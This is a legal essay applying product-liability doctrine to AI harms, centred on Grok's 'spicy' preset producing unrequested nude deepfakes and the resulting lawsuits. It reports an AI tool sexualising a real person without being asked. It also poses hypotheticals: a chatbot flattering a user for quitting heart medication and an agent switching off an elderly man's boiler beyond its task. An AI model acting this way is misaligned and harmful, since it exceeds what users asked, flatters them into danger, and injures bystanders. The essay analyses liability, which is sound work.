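The California Supreme Court's *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994) narrowed the first branch, the consumer-expectations test. Another car had skidded into Terri Soule's Camaro and torn loose a wheel, which she said smashed the floor into her feet and broke her ankles. A jury awarded her $1.65 million after the judge let it consider consumer expectations. The court held that this instruction was a mistake because ordinary drivers don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in an oblique collision at a disputed speed. The mistake was harmless because both sides had relied on expert evidence at trial. The court reserved the test for cases in which users' "everyday experience" shows that a design "violated minimum safety assumptions".

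Some failures clearly meet that standard. Drivers expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight or catch fire in a two-mile-an-hour collision. *Soule* recounts *Akers v. Kelly Co.* (1985), in which a dockboard, a hinged metal bridge between a loading dock and a truck, flew apart and injured a worker. The lower court thought that a juror who had never seen a dockboard could still conclude, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that."

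Both sides have good reason to fight over which test applies. Under the consumer-expectations test, the manufacturer may not defend itself with expert evidence that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Experts also may not testify about what ordinary consumers expect, although the court left room for such testimony about specialised products that few jurors have used.

The consumer expectations test can apply to a complex product. In *McCabe v. American Honda* (2002), the manufacturer argued that airbags involve technology beyond a consumer's experience, but the appeals court applied the test to an airbag that had failed to open in a serious crash. Drivers know what an airbag is for, even though they may know nothing about crash sensors. In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), the California Court of Appeal had declined to apply the test to an airbag in a minor collision. Judges could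 divide over chatbots in the same way, since people use them daily with little idea of how they work.

The newest application of the consumer-expectations test, the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), should worry plaintiffs. A woman left the key fob in her four-day-old Model X with the doors open. Her two-and-a-half-year-old son climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her. She argued that nobody expects a toddler to be able to do that. The court accepted that this might be true but ruled against her. It reasoned that almost every injury is unexpected, so if surprise were enough, every product that hurt someone would be defective. She had not identified a safety feature that ordinary consumers take for granted, and she had given up the risk-benefit argument before trial, so she had no case left.

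A plaintiff suing over output that went beyond the user's request therefore needs more than a shocking transcript. The plaintiff must identify a minimum level of safety that users already expect, and would be unwise to plead the consumer-expectations test alone.

### The "spicy" preset

Jess Weatherbed's test of Grok Imagine in August 2025 is a good place to look for such a minimum. *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (The Verge, 2025) recounts that she typed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" and received more than 30 still images, several of which already showed the singer in revealing clothes. She chose to turn one of Swift in a silver skirt and halter top into a video. The app offered four presets: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. She selected Spicy and confirmed a birth year. Her first attempt with the video tool produced a clip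 of Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing in a thong before a crowd, although the prompt had not mentioned nudity.

The preset did not do this every time. It produced only suggestive movement with some other pictures of Swift, though Weatherbed reports that in several it removed most of Swift's clothing. When Weatherbed typed a request for nude pictures, the image generator returned blank squares. When she applied Spicy to generated pictures of children, it added only generic movement. xAI's policy banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner".

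Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025) reported that X, the social network that carries Grok, had not commented and that Elon Musk spent the day promoting the tool. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that users complained in October that Grok had begun to block explicit videos made from uploaded pictures, and in December that it had tightened its restrictions more widely. These complaints are weak evidence of what xAI changed.

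X made its first detailed announcement on 14 January 2026, after an international outcry over users who had Grok undress women and children in photographs. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It also blocked users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal. The editing ban mainly addressed Grok's compliance with users' requests, such as "remove her clothes". Weatherbed had complained about a case in which nobody typed such a request.

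The changes seem to have helped, but they did not solve the problem. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a WIRED investigation that found dozens of sexualised images and videos made without the subjects' consent. Researchers told WIRED that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had not shown that its safeguards worked.

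### What choosing "spicy" asks for

xAI could say that Weatherbed got what she chose. She passed over Normal, picked a label with an obvious sexual meaning and confirmed her age. Before the launch, an xAI employee had announced that the mode "can do nudity", TIME (2025) reported. A user who had seen that post could hardly call nudity a surprise. Other early users treated undressing as the point of the feature, to judge by the posts collected in PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025).

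But the same employee's post was later deleted, and Grok's own description of the mode, which PetaPixel quotes, promised only "provocative elements". That label describes a tone. The prompt named the person in the video, asking for Taylor Swift at a music festival. A user can want risqué material without asking to undress a named woman, which would harm her and could get the user into legal trouble if the video spreads. Anyone whose direct request had produced a blank square would have had particular reason to think that the tool did not undress real people.

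Contract law offers a way to interpret the one-word instruction. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) collects cases in which courts ignored what a speaker privately meant and asked how a reasonable person would have understood the words. One court held that a company president had renewed an employee's contract by telling him, when he threatened to leave, "go ahead, you're all right". Another held that Pepsi did not owe a teenager a Harrier jet, since the offer in its commercial was a joke. A reasonable person who received Weatherbed's picture with the word "spicy" might have made the dancing more suggestive, but would have checked with her before producing a nude video of Taylor Swift.

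The case against xAI is therefore stronger, but only because the video showed a real person. If the prompt had described an invented adult, jurors could easily decide that the label means partial nudity. Musk draws a similar line. According to IBTimes UK, he has said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans". Jurors could apply that distinction without an engineer's testimony, so the Swift video probably satisfies *Soule*.

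Under this test, it does not matter whether xAI intended the result. A plaintiff would not have to prove that it was misogyny "by design", as Clare McGlynn, a law professor who helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC, according to Firstpost. A harder problem is that section 402A covers physical harm to people and property, whereas a fake nude video mainly injures someone's dignity and reputation. A court would have to extend strict liability to cover that kind of injury, even if the output plainly defeated consumers' expectations.

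### Whose expectations count when the victim is a bystander

The video harmed Swift, not Weatherbed, and Swift had not bought the tool, chosen a preset or seen any warning. The California Supreme Court's *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969) established that bystanders like her can sue under strict liability. Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new Rambler station wagon when it swerved across the road and hit Anna Waters's car. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose. Waters had no dealings with American Motors, but the court let her claim go forward alongside Elmore's.

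The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, "if anything", more protection than buyers, because a driver coming the other way, unlike the buyer, cannot inspect the car or choose a reputable manufacturer. It did not matter that American Motors had never promised Waters that the car was safe.

*Elmore* did not settle whose expectations define the defect. It did not need to, because neither drivers nor pedestrians expect a drive shaft to fall out. With Grok, the answer could decide the case. If the standard is what people who select Spicy expect, a bystander is held to the expectations of the tool's most adventurous users. *Soule* contains language for both sides. It quotes an earlier case that used the expectations of "the general public as represented by the ordinary consumer", but its footnote on specialised products refers to the minimum expectations of "those who do use it".

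The general public is the better choice here, since *Elmore* protected bystanders because they had no say in the matter. Bystanders do not need to know much about image generators to have expectations of them, though a company might object to their ignorance. A pedestrian who cannot explain how brakes work still expects cars to stay off the pavement, and someone who has never opened Grok can expect it not to undress her because a stranger chose a mood for a video.

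### Encouragement and unauthorised action

A model's words can defeat a consumer's expectations just as plainly. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a packing list for a week's hike and mentions that she has stopped taking her heart medication. The chatbot gives her the list and congratulates her on trusting her body. She collapses on the third day. Most jurors have asked someone for a list, and they would not need a cardiologist's testimony to conclude that the chatbot should not have praised her decision.

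Now suppose she has talked to the chatbot every night for four months about her distrust of doctors, and each reply agrees with her a little more than the last. At some point it should have disagreed or urged her to see someone, but jurors don't know from common experience when that point was. They would want to hear from people who study long conversations and know how earlier interruptions would have burdened other users. Under *Soule*, that evidence belongs to the risk-utility test. Adam Raine's parents allege both kinds of failure. The alleged offer to draft a suicide note resembles the car exploding at a stoplight, while the alleged months of agreeable replies are closer to Soule's collision.

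Suppose a man asks an AI agent to compare heating tariffs for his elderly father's house. The agent works out that the cheapest option is no heating and uses the father's account to turn off the boiler in January. Every juror knows that comparing prices does not include switching anything off. If the man had instead told the agent to cut the bill, and it had lowered the night temperature based on a bad weather forecast, the jury would have to decide how often an agent should stop to ask permission, and few people have a settled view on that. In *Harcourt*, the judges doubted that assumptions about ordinary cars applied to a Tesla with unusual controls, and agents are less familiar than any car.

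A developer will also point out that such outputs are rare, occurring perhaps once in 10,000 requests. But rarity cannot decide whether the test applies, since the test covers cars that explode at stoplights, which hardly ever happens. California courts have refused to apply it to a rare side effect of a drug, but drugs are different because consumers know too little about how they work to say how safe one should be. Consumers do know what a packing list is for, so they can say what a model should do when asked for one.

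### Warnings and common knowledge

Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and most people have heard that they do. Comment i bases the standard on what the community knows about a product, so a company can argue that its users knew to expect mistakes. Two California cases described in *Soule* support the argument. In one, a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from tampons in 1980 could rely on consumer expectations because she fell ill before the danger was widely known, which suggests that later users might have had a weaker claim. In the other, a woman who had expected her breast implants to last a lifetime lost after surgeons testified that such implants can be expected to fail.

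A notice can lower expectations only about the danger it describes. "Can make mistakes" prepares a user for a wrong date in a history essay, but not for a packing list request that brings praise for abandoning heart medicine. Grok's spicy mode came with its own warning, quoted by The Free Press Journal: "Please do not generate or spread content that violates local laws and morals." That warning covers the user's behaviour, not the possibility that the tool may add the offending content to an innocent request. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was much more specific in May 2026, but in a disclosure to potential investors, which ordinary users do not read. The disclosure, quoted by IBTimes UK, listed "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among the risks of Grok's more permissive modes.

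Consumers can also reasonably believe a chatbot even if they know that chatbots sometimes err. Rane mentions a Canadian tribunal that held an airline to information its chatbot had invented, because customers could reasonably take it as true. The tribunal was not deciding a product-liability claim, but its reasoning applies to such claims because people keep relying on a tool for the job its owner offers it for, even if they know it sometimes fails.

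Each report of Grok undressing someone in an image makes the next incident less surprising, so if liability depends on what consumers expect, the company with the worst record could owe its users the least. The *Barker* court refused to let "the low esteem in which the public might hold a dangerous product" reduce the maker's responsibility. It cited a power mower with an unguarded hole, which a jury could find defective even though any buyer could see the danger. A California plaintiff whose expectations had fallen could use the risk-benefit branch instead, but a state that followed comment i alone would not offer that alternative.

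Terms of service that limit liability raise a separate, contractual question. They have little force against a bystander, because under *Elmore* a manufacturer can be strictly liable to people who never accepted the limit.

### Geistfeld's case for malfunctions

Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who is drafting the American Law Institute's principles on civil liability for AI, wants to make consumer expectations central to strict liability again. The argument of his *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), as set out in The ALI Adviser, begins with the Third Restatement, which treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. That works for an airbag, which its manufacturer intends to open in response to particular physical triggers. If it does so and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned.

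Developers often define AI safety measures by the outcome they want, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any harm the measure was meant to prevent then counts as a departure from the developer's intention, however carefully the developer built the measure. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax". Suppose an image tool adds nudity to 1,000 ordinary requests a day, and a new filter would catch 990 of them. A developer that installs the filter has declared that it intends to prevent unrequested nudity, so it is strictly liable for the ten that get through. The law would favor a rival without the filter, even though its tool is more dangerous, because its 1,000 victims would have to prove a design defect.

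His solution is to define a defect as a malfunction that frustrates consumer expectations. He argues that section 402A originally meant this, and he bases the section on a warranty imposed by tort law. Unlike a contractual warranty, this warranty protects people who did not buy the product, and the seller cannot disclaim it. A court would compare the safety measure's performance with what consumers expected of it, and consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect perfection. The developer with the filter would therefore no longer be automatically liable for the last ten images.

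The malfunction theory suits excess output well. The evidence of xAI's intentions conflicts, since an employee advertised nudity while the company's policy prohibited pornographic likenesses. A judge looking for a departure from those intentions would have to choose between the two pieces of evidence. Under Geistfeld's approach, it is enough that a request for a festival video produced something much more harmful than users would expect. The plaintiff also does not have to find the fault inside the model. Geistfeld reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many scholars think AI's opacity will usually make defects impossible to prove, and would therefore hold companies liable without that proof. He regards the usual argument for such liability as biased. A malfunction theory makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect but still requires them to prove one.

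The perfection tax may be a smaller threat than he suggests. Courts that follow *Ledesma*, the Texas truck case, don't have to treat every missed goal as a manufacturing defect, so they could protect the developer with the filter without reviving section 402A.

Geistfeld's own test has a deeper problem because it relies on expectations that consumers may not have. Hardly anyone knows whether a filter that misses one explicit image in a hundred is a good filter. *Soule* excludes the consumer-expectations test in that situation, and Geistfeld relies on the warning to set the missing expectations. But the developer writes the warning, so a company could announce that its tool "may produce explicit or harmful content at any time", wait for users to click past the notice, and then argue that no output had frustrated anyone's expectations.

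Geistfeld can answer that the warning must be adequate and must concern inherent dangers. A vague notice would fail the first condition. xAI would struggle with the second, because its image generator already refused direct requests for nudity, so undressing Swift was hardly an unavoidable risk of making videos. This answer works for gross failures but is much weaker in the case of the woman who talked to her chatbot for four months. Some excessive agreement may be unavoidable in any current model, and a jury would have to know how much to decide whether the warning was honest. A court that adopted the theory would also have to decide whether a warning to users limits the claims of people who never saw it. The reasoning in *Elmore* suggests that those claims should not be limited.

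## Weighing the risk of a design against its usefulness

Most American courts use the risk-utility test for questions that jurors cannot answer from everyday experience, such as how much agreement is too much in a chatbot, or how many harmless pictures a filter may block by mistake. The test can protect the maker of a very useful product with a small, unavoidable risk that consumers did not know about. It can also help someone hurt by an obvious danger that the maker could easily have removed. Myers (1995), in *Dean John Wade and the Law of Torts*, counts both results as advantages over the consumer-expectations test.

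### The Hand formula

The arithmetic behind the test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge in New York harbour. In January 1944 two men working with a tug carelessly checked the mooring lines of the barge, the *Anna C*. It drifted off with five other barges and struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat. But the bargee, employed to look after the barge, had been away for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

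Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that she would break loose, the gravity *L* of the injury if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that *P* was high because crews were constantly moving barges in a busy wartime harbour. He counted more than a bargee's wages in *B*, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

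With a generative model, *P* is the excess rate, *L* is the average harm from an excess output, and *B* is the total burden a safer design would place on the company and its users. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so a precaution's burden is best compared with the harm it would prevent. Green (1995), in *The Schizophrenia of Risk-Benefit Analysis in Design Defect Litigation*, describes this as weighing the extra safety against the extra cost of obtaining it. He counts lost time, leisure and attractiveness as costs, as well as money.

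### Wade's seven factors

In 1973, the leading tort scholar John Wade proposed that courts judge product designs in a similar way. Four of his seven factors concern the product: its usefulness to the user and the public, the likelihood and seriousness of injury, the availability of a safer substitute, and the manufacturer's ability to remove the danger without making the product useless or too expensive. Two concern the user's ability to avoid the danger by taking care and the user's awareness of it from a warning or common knowledge. The last is the manufacturer's ability to spread the loss through its prices or insurance.

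The list spread widely. New York courts use a similar list from *Voss v. Black & Decker* (1983), which *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) applies to AI systems. But the factors about the user fit badly when an image tool digitally undresses a bystander, because she cannot protect herself by using the tool carefully. The loss-spreading factor has no counterpart in Hand's formula, and it favours the plaintiff against any large company, however good the design.

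Wade also did not assign weights to the factors. Viscusi (1990) accepted many of the traditional factors as legitimate but found that they gave courts no framework for consistent judgments. Myers reports that Wade did not want judges to read the list to juries, but is not entirely persuaded by Wade's reasons.

### The demand for an alternative design

The Third Restatement puts the burden of proving the comparison on the plaintiff, who must identify a reasonable alternative design and show under section 2(b) that the product was "not reasonably safe" without it. Aaron Twerski and James Henderson, who drafted the section, admit that they were restating Hand's test for negligence. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009), they explain that they kept the word "negligence" out of the rule because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. They did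 not want people to remember them as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability".

The requirement makes sense because, as Green argues following the law professor Gary Schwartz, nobody can meaningfully balance a design's risks and benefits without another design to compare it with. An image tool's usefulness counts in its favour only to the extent that a safer version would be less useful.

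The objection to weighing risk against usefulness is that plaintiffs may have to show a safer alternative design. In *Rahmig v. Mosley Machinery Co.* (1987), the Nebraska Supreme Court refused to require this because it thought doing so would restore the burden that strict liability was meant to remove. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) describes the decision as typical of courts that favour the older consumer-expectations test. This burden is heavier with a generative model, because an injured user can hardly train a safer one to show the jury.

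### *Barker*'s second branch

California deals with this difficulty by reversing the burden of proof. Under the second branch of *Barker*, the plaintiff need only show that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury may consider the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and the drawbacks of the safer design for the product and the consumer.

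The California Supreme Court reasoned that most of this evidence is technical and that the manufacturer has it. The court also specified that the manufacturer must persuade the jury, not just produce some evidence, so the manufacturer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

California jurors judge a design with hindsight, so even a company that took every reasonable precaution can be liable. Most courts elsewhere do not hold a seller responsible for lacking information that was unavailable when it sold the product, according to Twerski and Henderson.

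The trial in *Barker* suggests what evidence a company might offer. Barker's expert said that the loader needed a seat belt and outriggers, which are arms that extend to the ground and steady a machine. The manufacturer's experts replied that outriggers would merely have given the loader the abilities of a crane, and that a seat belt would have stopped the operator from jumping clear in an emergency. A developer could similarly testify that a nudity filter would block anatomy diagrams, or that a chatbot that ended conversations about suicide would cut off people who needed to talk.

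### Which test the main states use

The states differ considerably, and some have changed their approach more than once. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), for example, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court overruled its 1978 precedent on design defects. The table follows Clune's survey of all fifty states and Washington, D.C.

| State | Rule for design defects |
|---|---|
| California | Risk-utility if the facts are too complex for everyday experience; otherwise the plaintiff may use either test |
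| Florida | Similar to California since a 2020 appeals court ruling, although the state's Supreme Court had rejected risk-utility in 2015 |
| Texas, Georgia, Michigan, Ohio | Risk-utility, and the plaintiff must show an alternative design |
| New York | The same for strict liability, but a separate warranty claim uses consumer expectations |
| Pennsylvania | The plaintiff may use either test or both |
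| Illinois | Either side may offer any evidence, but once one of them raises an alternative design, the jury hears only the risk-utility instruction |
| New Jersey | Risk-utility, except for patently obvious defects |

Under the Illinois rule, a developer that fears the jury's everyday expectations can bring up an alternative design itself, argue that that design would have worked badly, and so move the case to the risk-utility test.

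Scholars disagree about how common the alternative-design requirement is. Sharkey writes that courts have not widely adopted it. Twerski and Henderson say that in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim reaches the jury only if the plaintiff has plausible proof of a safer design. Clune counts 16 jurisdictions that combine a risk-utility test with the requirement, and another five that require an alternative design even though their juries hear a consumer-expectations instruction. Seven states keep the classic consumer-expectations test and do not require an alternative design.

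Much of the disagreement is about whether to count the rules that courts announce or the evidence that plaintiffs need in practice. Clune cites a survey by Twerski which found that even in the seven states, plaintiffs almost always offered an alternative design. A plaintiff would therefore be unwise to sue an AI developer in any state without offering one.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An image service handles 100 million requests a year. One request in 100,000 produces a sexual image of a real person that the user did not ask for, which makes 1,000 such images a year. Each image does $20,000 of harm, so the annual harm is $20 million. The service has no filter, and a plaintiff proposes one that would stop 90% of the images, preventing $18 million of harm a year.

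The filter costs $3 million a year to run. It also wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests, or 100,000 a year, and each mistake costs the user $5 in time and frustration. That adds $500,000, for a total burden of $3.5 million. Leaving the filter out is a defect because the company could prevent 18 cents of harm per request at a cost of 3.5 cents.

Now suppose the filter is cruder and wrongly blocks 5% of requests. Users lose $25 million a year, the burden rises to $28 million, and the result reverses. The break-even rate *w* of wrongful blocking is the one at which the burden equals the harm prevented:

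$3 million + (100 million × *w* × $5) = $18 million, so *w* = 3%

Developers can measure this rate for a real classifier, and the experts at trial would probably spend much of their time on it. If the jury could not tell from their evidence whether the rate was above or below 3%, the company would lose in California and the plaintiff would lose in Texas.

Suppose next that the company installs the better filter. About 100 images a year still get through and do $2 million of harm. A second filter would stop 90% of those and prevent $1.8 million of harm, but the test does not require it because its burden, again $3.5 million, is greater than the harm it would prevent.

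| Precaution | Harm prevented | Burden | Is leaving it out a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter, wrongly blocking 0.1% | $18 million | $3.5 million | Yes |
| First filter, wrongly blocking 5% | $18 million | $28 million | No |
| Second filter, added to the better first one | $1.8 million | $3.5 million | No |

A plaintiff could try to justify the second filter by presenting both filters as one package, which would prevent $19.8 million of harm for $7 million. The package looks like a good deal only because the first filter prevents nearly all of that harm. Economists avoid this mistake by comparing marginal costs and benefits, meaning the cost and benefit that each further step adds.

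The company is not liable under this test for the 100 images its filter misses, so it avoids the "perfection tax" that worries Geistfeld. But the people in those images recover nothing on a design claim.

### What the arithmetic hides

The harm of a fake sexual image has no market price, so whether a design passes the test can depend on the dollar value a jury assigns to that harm. The crude filter, which wrongly blocks 5% of requests, costs $28 million and stops 900 images. It fails the test if each image does $20,000 of harm, but would pass if each did more than about $31,000. Reasonable jurors could easily differ by that much, and they would differ more over the value to assign to a teenager's death.

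Averages also hide differences between cases. The total harm would still be $20 million, and the formula would give the same answer, if 990 of the images did no harm because nobody shared them and the other ten did $2 million each. But the jury would almost certainly be looking at one of those ten. The $5 figure hides differences too, because the filter might block a joke picture for one user and an illustration for a medical leaflet for another.

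The losses and benefits also go to different people. Without the crude filter, the company saves $3 million and its users avoid $25 million of annoyance, $5 at a time. But 900 people a year each suffer $20,000 of harm from a tool they may never have used. This counts as an improvement in the cost-benefit analysis because the total cost is lower. Green observes that such analysis leaves out the fairness of who gains and who loses.

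*Elmore* favoured bystanders because they cannot choose the product that hurts them. *Barker* lets the jury count harm to bystanders, but the formula gives a dollar of their loss no more weight than a dollar's worth of annoyance to a user.

Courts do not have to apply the formula so literally. Green distinguishes a precise economic version of risk-benefit analysis, which minimises total cost, from a looser one based on what is reasonable. Green finds that courts use both, often without noticing that they conflict. Under the looser version, jurors could decide that sparing users some irritation does not justify 900 sexual images of real people, even if the total benefits outweigh the total harm. That would be fairer to the bystanders, but the looser version makes the law harder for a developer to predict.

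A developer that does the calculation in advance takes a different risk. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court condemned Ford for weighing human injuries against costs when it designed the Pinto. Other courts have praised the same kind of weighing as the proper test of negligence. An internal memo that assigns a cost of $20,000 to each sexual image could help a company meet its burden of proof under *Barker*, but the plaintiff's lawyer could also use it against the company at trial.

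### One feature or the whole model

A company would prefer to weigh the harm against the usefulness of its whole product, but almost any popular product could keep a dangerous feature under that test. If each of the 100 million requests is worth $5 to the user, the image service provides $500 million of benefits a year and causes $20 million of harm. It would pass the test without a filter, even though a filter that costs $3.5 million would prevent $18 million of that harm.

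Twerski and Henderson call that comparison "aggregative" and reject it in favour of a marginal one, in which the court considers whether a safer, cost-effective version of the same kind of product was available. They worried mainly that juries would use the aggregative comparison in the opposite way, to condemn an entire category of product, and they write that American courts have never imposed such liability.

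*Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases* argues that when judges describe the risk-utility test, they mean a "microbalance" of the costs and benefits of the one feature that the plaintiff says was missing, and that this is what juries normally decide. The paper surveys appellate decisions across the country and finds that courts usually speak of the product's risks and utility. It argues that this wording is wrong because it describes weighing the whole product.

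The narrower comparison generally helps a plaintiff who complains of excess output. The developer can't defend unrequested nudity by pointing to the essays and recipes its model also writes, unless the fix would make those worse. The nudity is usually worth little to the user, so the developer's case depends on the side effects of removing it.

The narrower comparison works less well against a tool whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs. A version that left their clothes on would be a different product, so there may be no safer design to propose. A plaintiff would then want the aggregate comparison, because the tool as a whole may do more harm than good. *Barker* helps that plaintiff more than section 2(b) does, because it lets the jury weigh the benefits of "the challenged design" and makes an alternative design only one consideration.

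### Whether a jury can do the weighing

Hylton (2013) notes that Viscusi, in a 1991 book on reforming product liability, criticized design-defect cases in particular. A general-purpose model makes the jury's task harder, because the same system drafts contracts, comforts lonely people and explains chemistry, and a change that improves one of these uses can make another worse.

*Barker* recognised a version of this problem in an earlier case about a car that exploded when its fuel tank was hit. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but caused more injuries in more common accidents. Jurors in a suit against OpenAI would hear from one bereaved family but not from users who might be worse off with a more cautious model. Another jury could reach the opposite verdict on the same design, and a developer with one model for the whole country could not easily satisfy both.

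Defenders of the test can answer that the jury only has to compare two versions of one feature, not decide whether ChatGPT is good for society. O'Neill and Damsky imagine a health insurer whose AI refuses to authorise an urgent heart procedure, and the patient dies. The plaintiff's safer design would have a doctor review high-risk cases. Jurors could compare the insurer's system with and without that review, even without knowing how the model reached its decision.

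Clune cites research and case law to argue that jurors can handle complex design cases. Jurors also need evidence to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, and Sharkey argues that product liability helps produce it by giving companies a reason to test and monitor their products. The first juries to consider chatbots may have poor data, but the data should improve in later cases.

Legislators would lack this knowledge too. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that they cannot gather the detailed, changing information needed to write good rules for a new technology, and he prefers to let courts adapt general principles case by case. His argument suggests that jurors' errors would be easier to correct than legislators', since a bad verdict binds fewer people than a bad statute, but it does not show that jurors would weigh the trade-offs correctly.

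The defenders' answer is convincing for filters, presets and defaults, which a company can switch on or off without changing the rest of the service. It is much less convincing for training, because a chatbot trained to agree less would answer almost every question somewhat differently. Comparing two versions of that "feature" would mean comparing two whole models. A developer that has withdrawn an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, has both versions and can send the same requests to each. If nobody has built the more candid model, the plaintiff has to prove how it would have behaved. In Texas, a lack of evidence on this point could end the claim, but in California it would count against the developer.

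## Stricter defaults and classifiers as safer designs

To hold a developer liable for not using a safer design, someone harmed by a model must show three things in most states: that the company could have used the design when it offered the model, that the design would probably have prevented the harm, and that it would not have been too expensive or made the model too much less useful. In California, under *Barker*, the company must justify its design, although the jury will still want to know what else the company could have done.

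Section 82.005 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code requires a safer design that would in reasonable probability have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk "without substantially impairing the product's utility". The design must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control.

Even a plaintiff who proposes such a design can lose. In *Genie Industries v. Matak* (2015), workers tried to move a tall lift while a colleague stood at the top, and it fell and killed him. The Texas Supreme Court found some evidence of a safer design but overturned the verdict for his family. It concluded that the lift was not unreasonably dangerous, because the misuse was plainly dangerous and very rare among the many uses of these lifts. A developer whose model adds something harmful once in ten million requests would cite that case.

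### The lawsuits over Grok

Three suits filed in early 2026 raise these questions about Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. SpaceX absorbed the company in February and renamed it SpaceXAI in July.

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued in New York on 15 January. According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*, she alleges that Grok produced images of her as a child in a string bikini and as an adult in explicit poses. She also says that Grok produced more images after replying that it would stop. Her amended complaint of 3 February pleads strict liability, negligence, defamation and several other claims (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

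A federal judge denied St. Clair an immediate order against xAI in January and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in the latest ruling, in July, a judge refused to pause the transfer while she asked the Second Circuit to intervene, because she had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed.

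A proposed class action followed on 23 January in federal court in California. In *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), a South Carolina woman says she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X and woke the next day to find that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. More than a hundred people viewed it in the three days before X took it down. She lost about five hours of unpaid work dealing with it.

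The case now has four plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. One of them does not appear to use X, and alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. On 30 July, Judge P. Casey Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their names secret, Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. He later declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

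In March, three Tennessee teenagers brought the third suit, also a proposed class action in California. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say a man used an app that relied on xAI's technology to turn the teenagers' photographs into sexual abuse images, which he traded online. An amended complaint of 14 July added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion image models anyone can download. The complaint includes a design-defect claim, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on that claim.

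The rulings so far concern where the cases proceed, whether they are paused and who may stay anonymous. The location may affect the design claims, because plaintiffs face stricter requirements under Texas law than under California law. A Texas court may be more likely to apply Texas law, although moving a case does not automatically change which state's law applies.

### The image estimates and what users had asked for

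The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center says it drew a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, and used software to identify photorealistic, sexualised pictures of people. About 65% of the sample qualified, and the Center applied that share to the total.

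With a sample of that size, chance alone would move the three million figure by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is much rougher because it rests on about 100 pictures in the sample. Allowing for chance, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, before counting mistakes in judging people's ages.

Doe's lawyers combine this estimate with one from the *New York Times*. They say that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and that the *Times* conservatively classed at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, as sexualised images of women. They then cite the Center's 65% and "just over three million" as a broader analysis, but 65% of 4.4 million is about 2.9 million. The figures differ because the Center counted a longer period, included men and children, and used a definition that covered ordinary swimwear and underwear.

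Neither estimate shows how often users got more than they asked for, because neither starts from ordinary requests. The Center did not examine the prompts, so its total includes pictures that users requested, pictures of people who had agreed, and possibly pictures that were revealing before Grok edited them.

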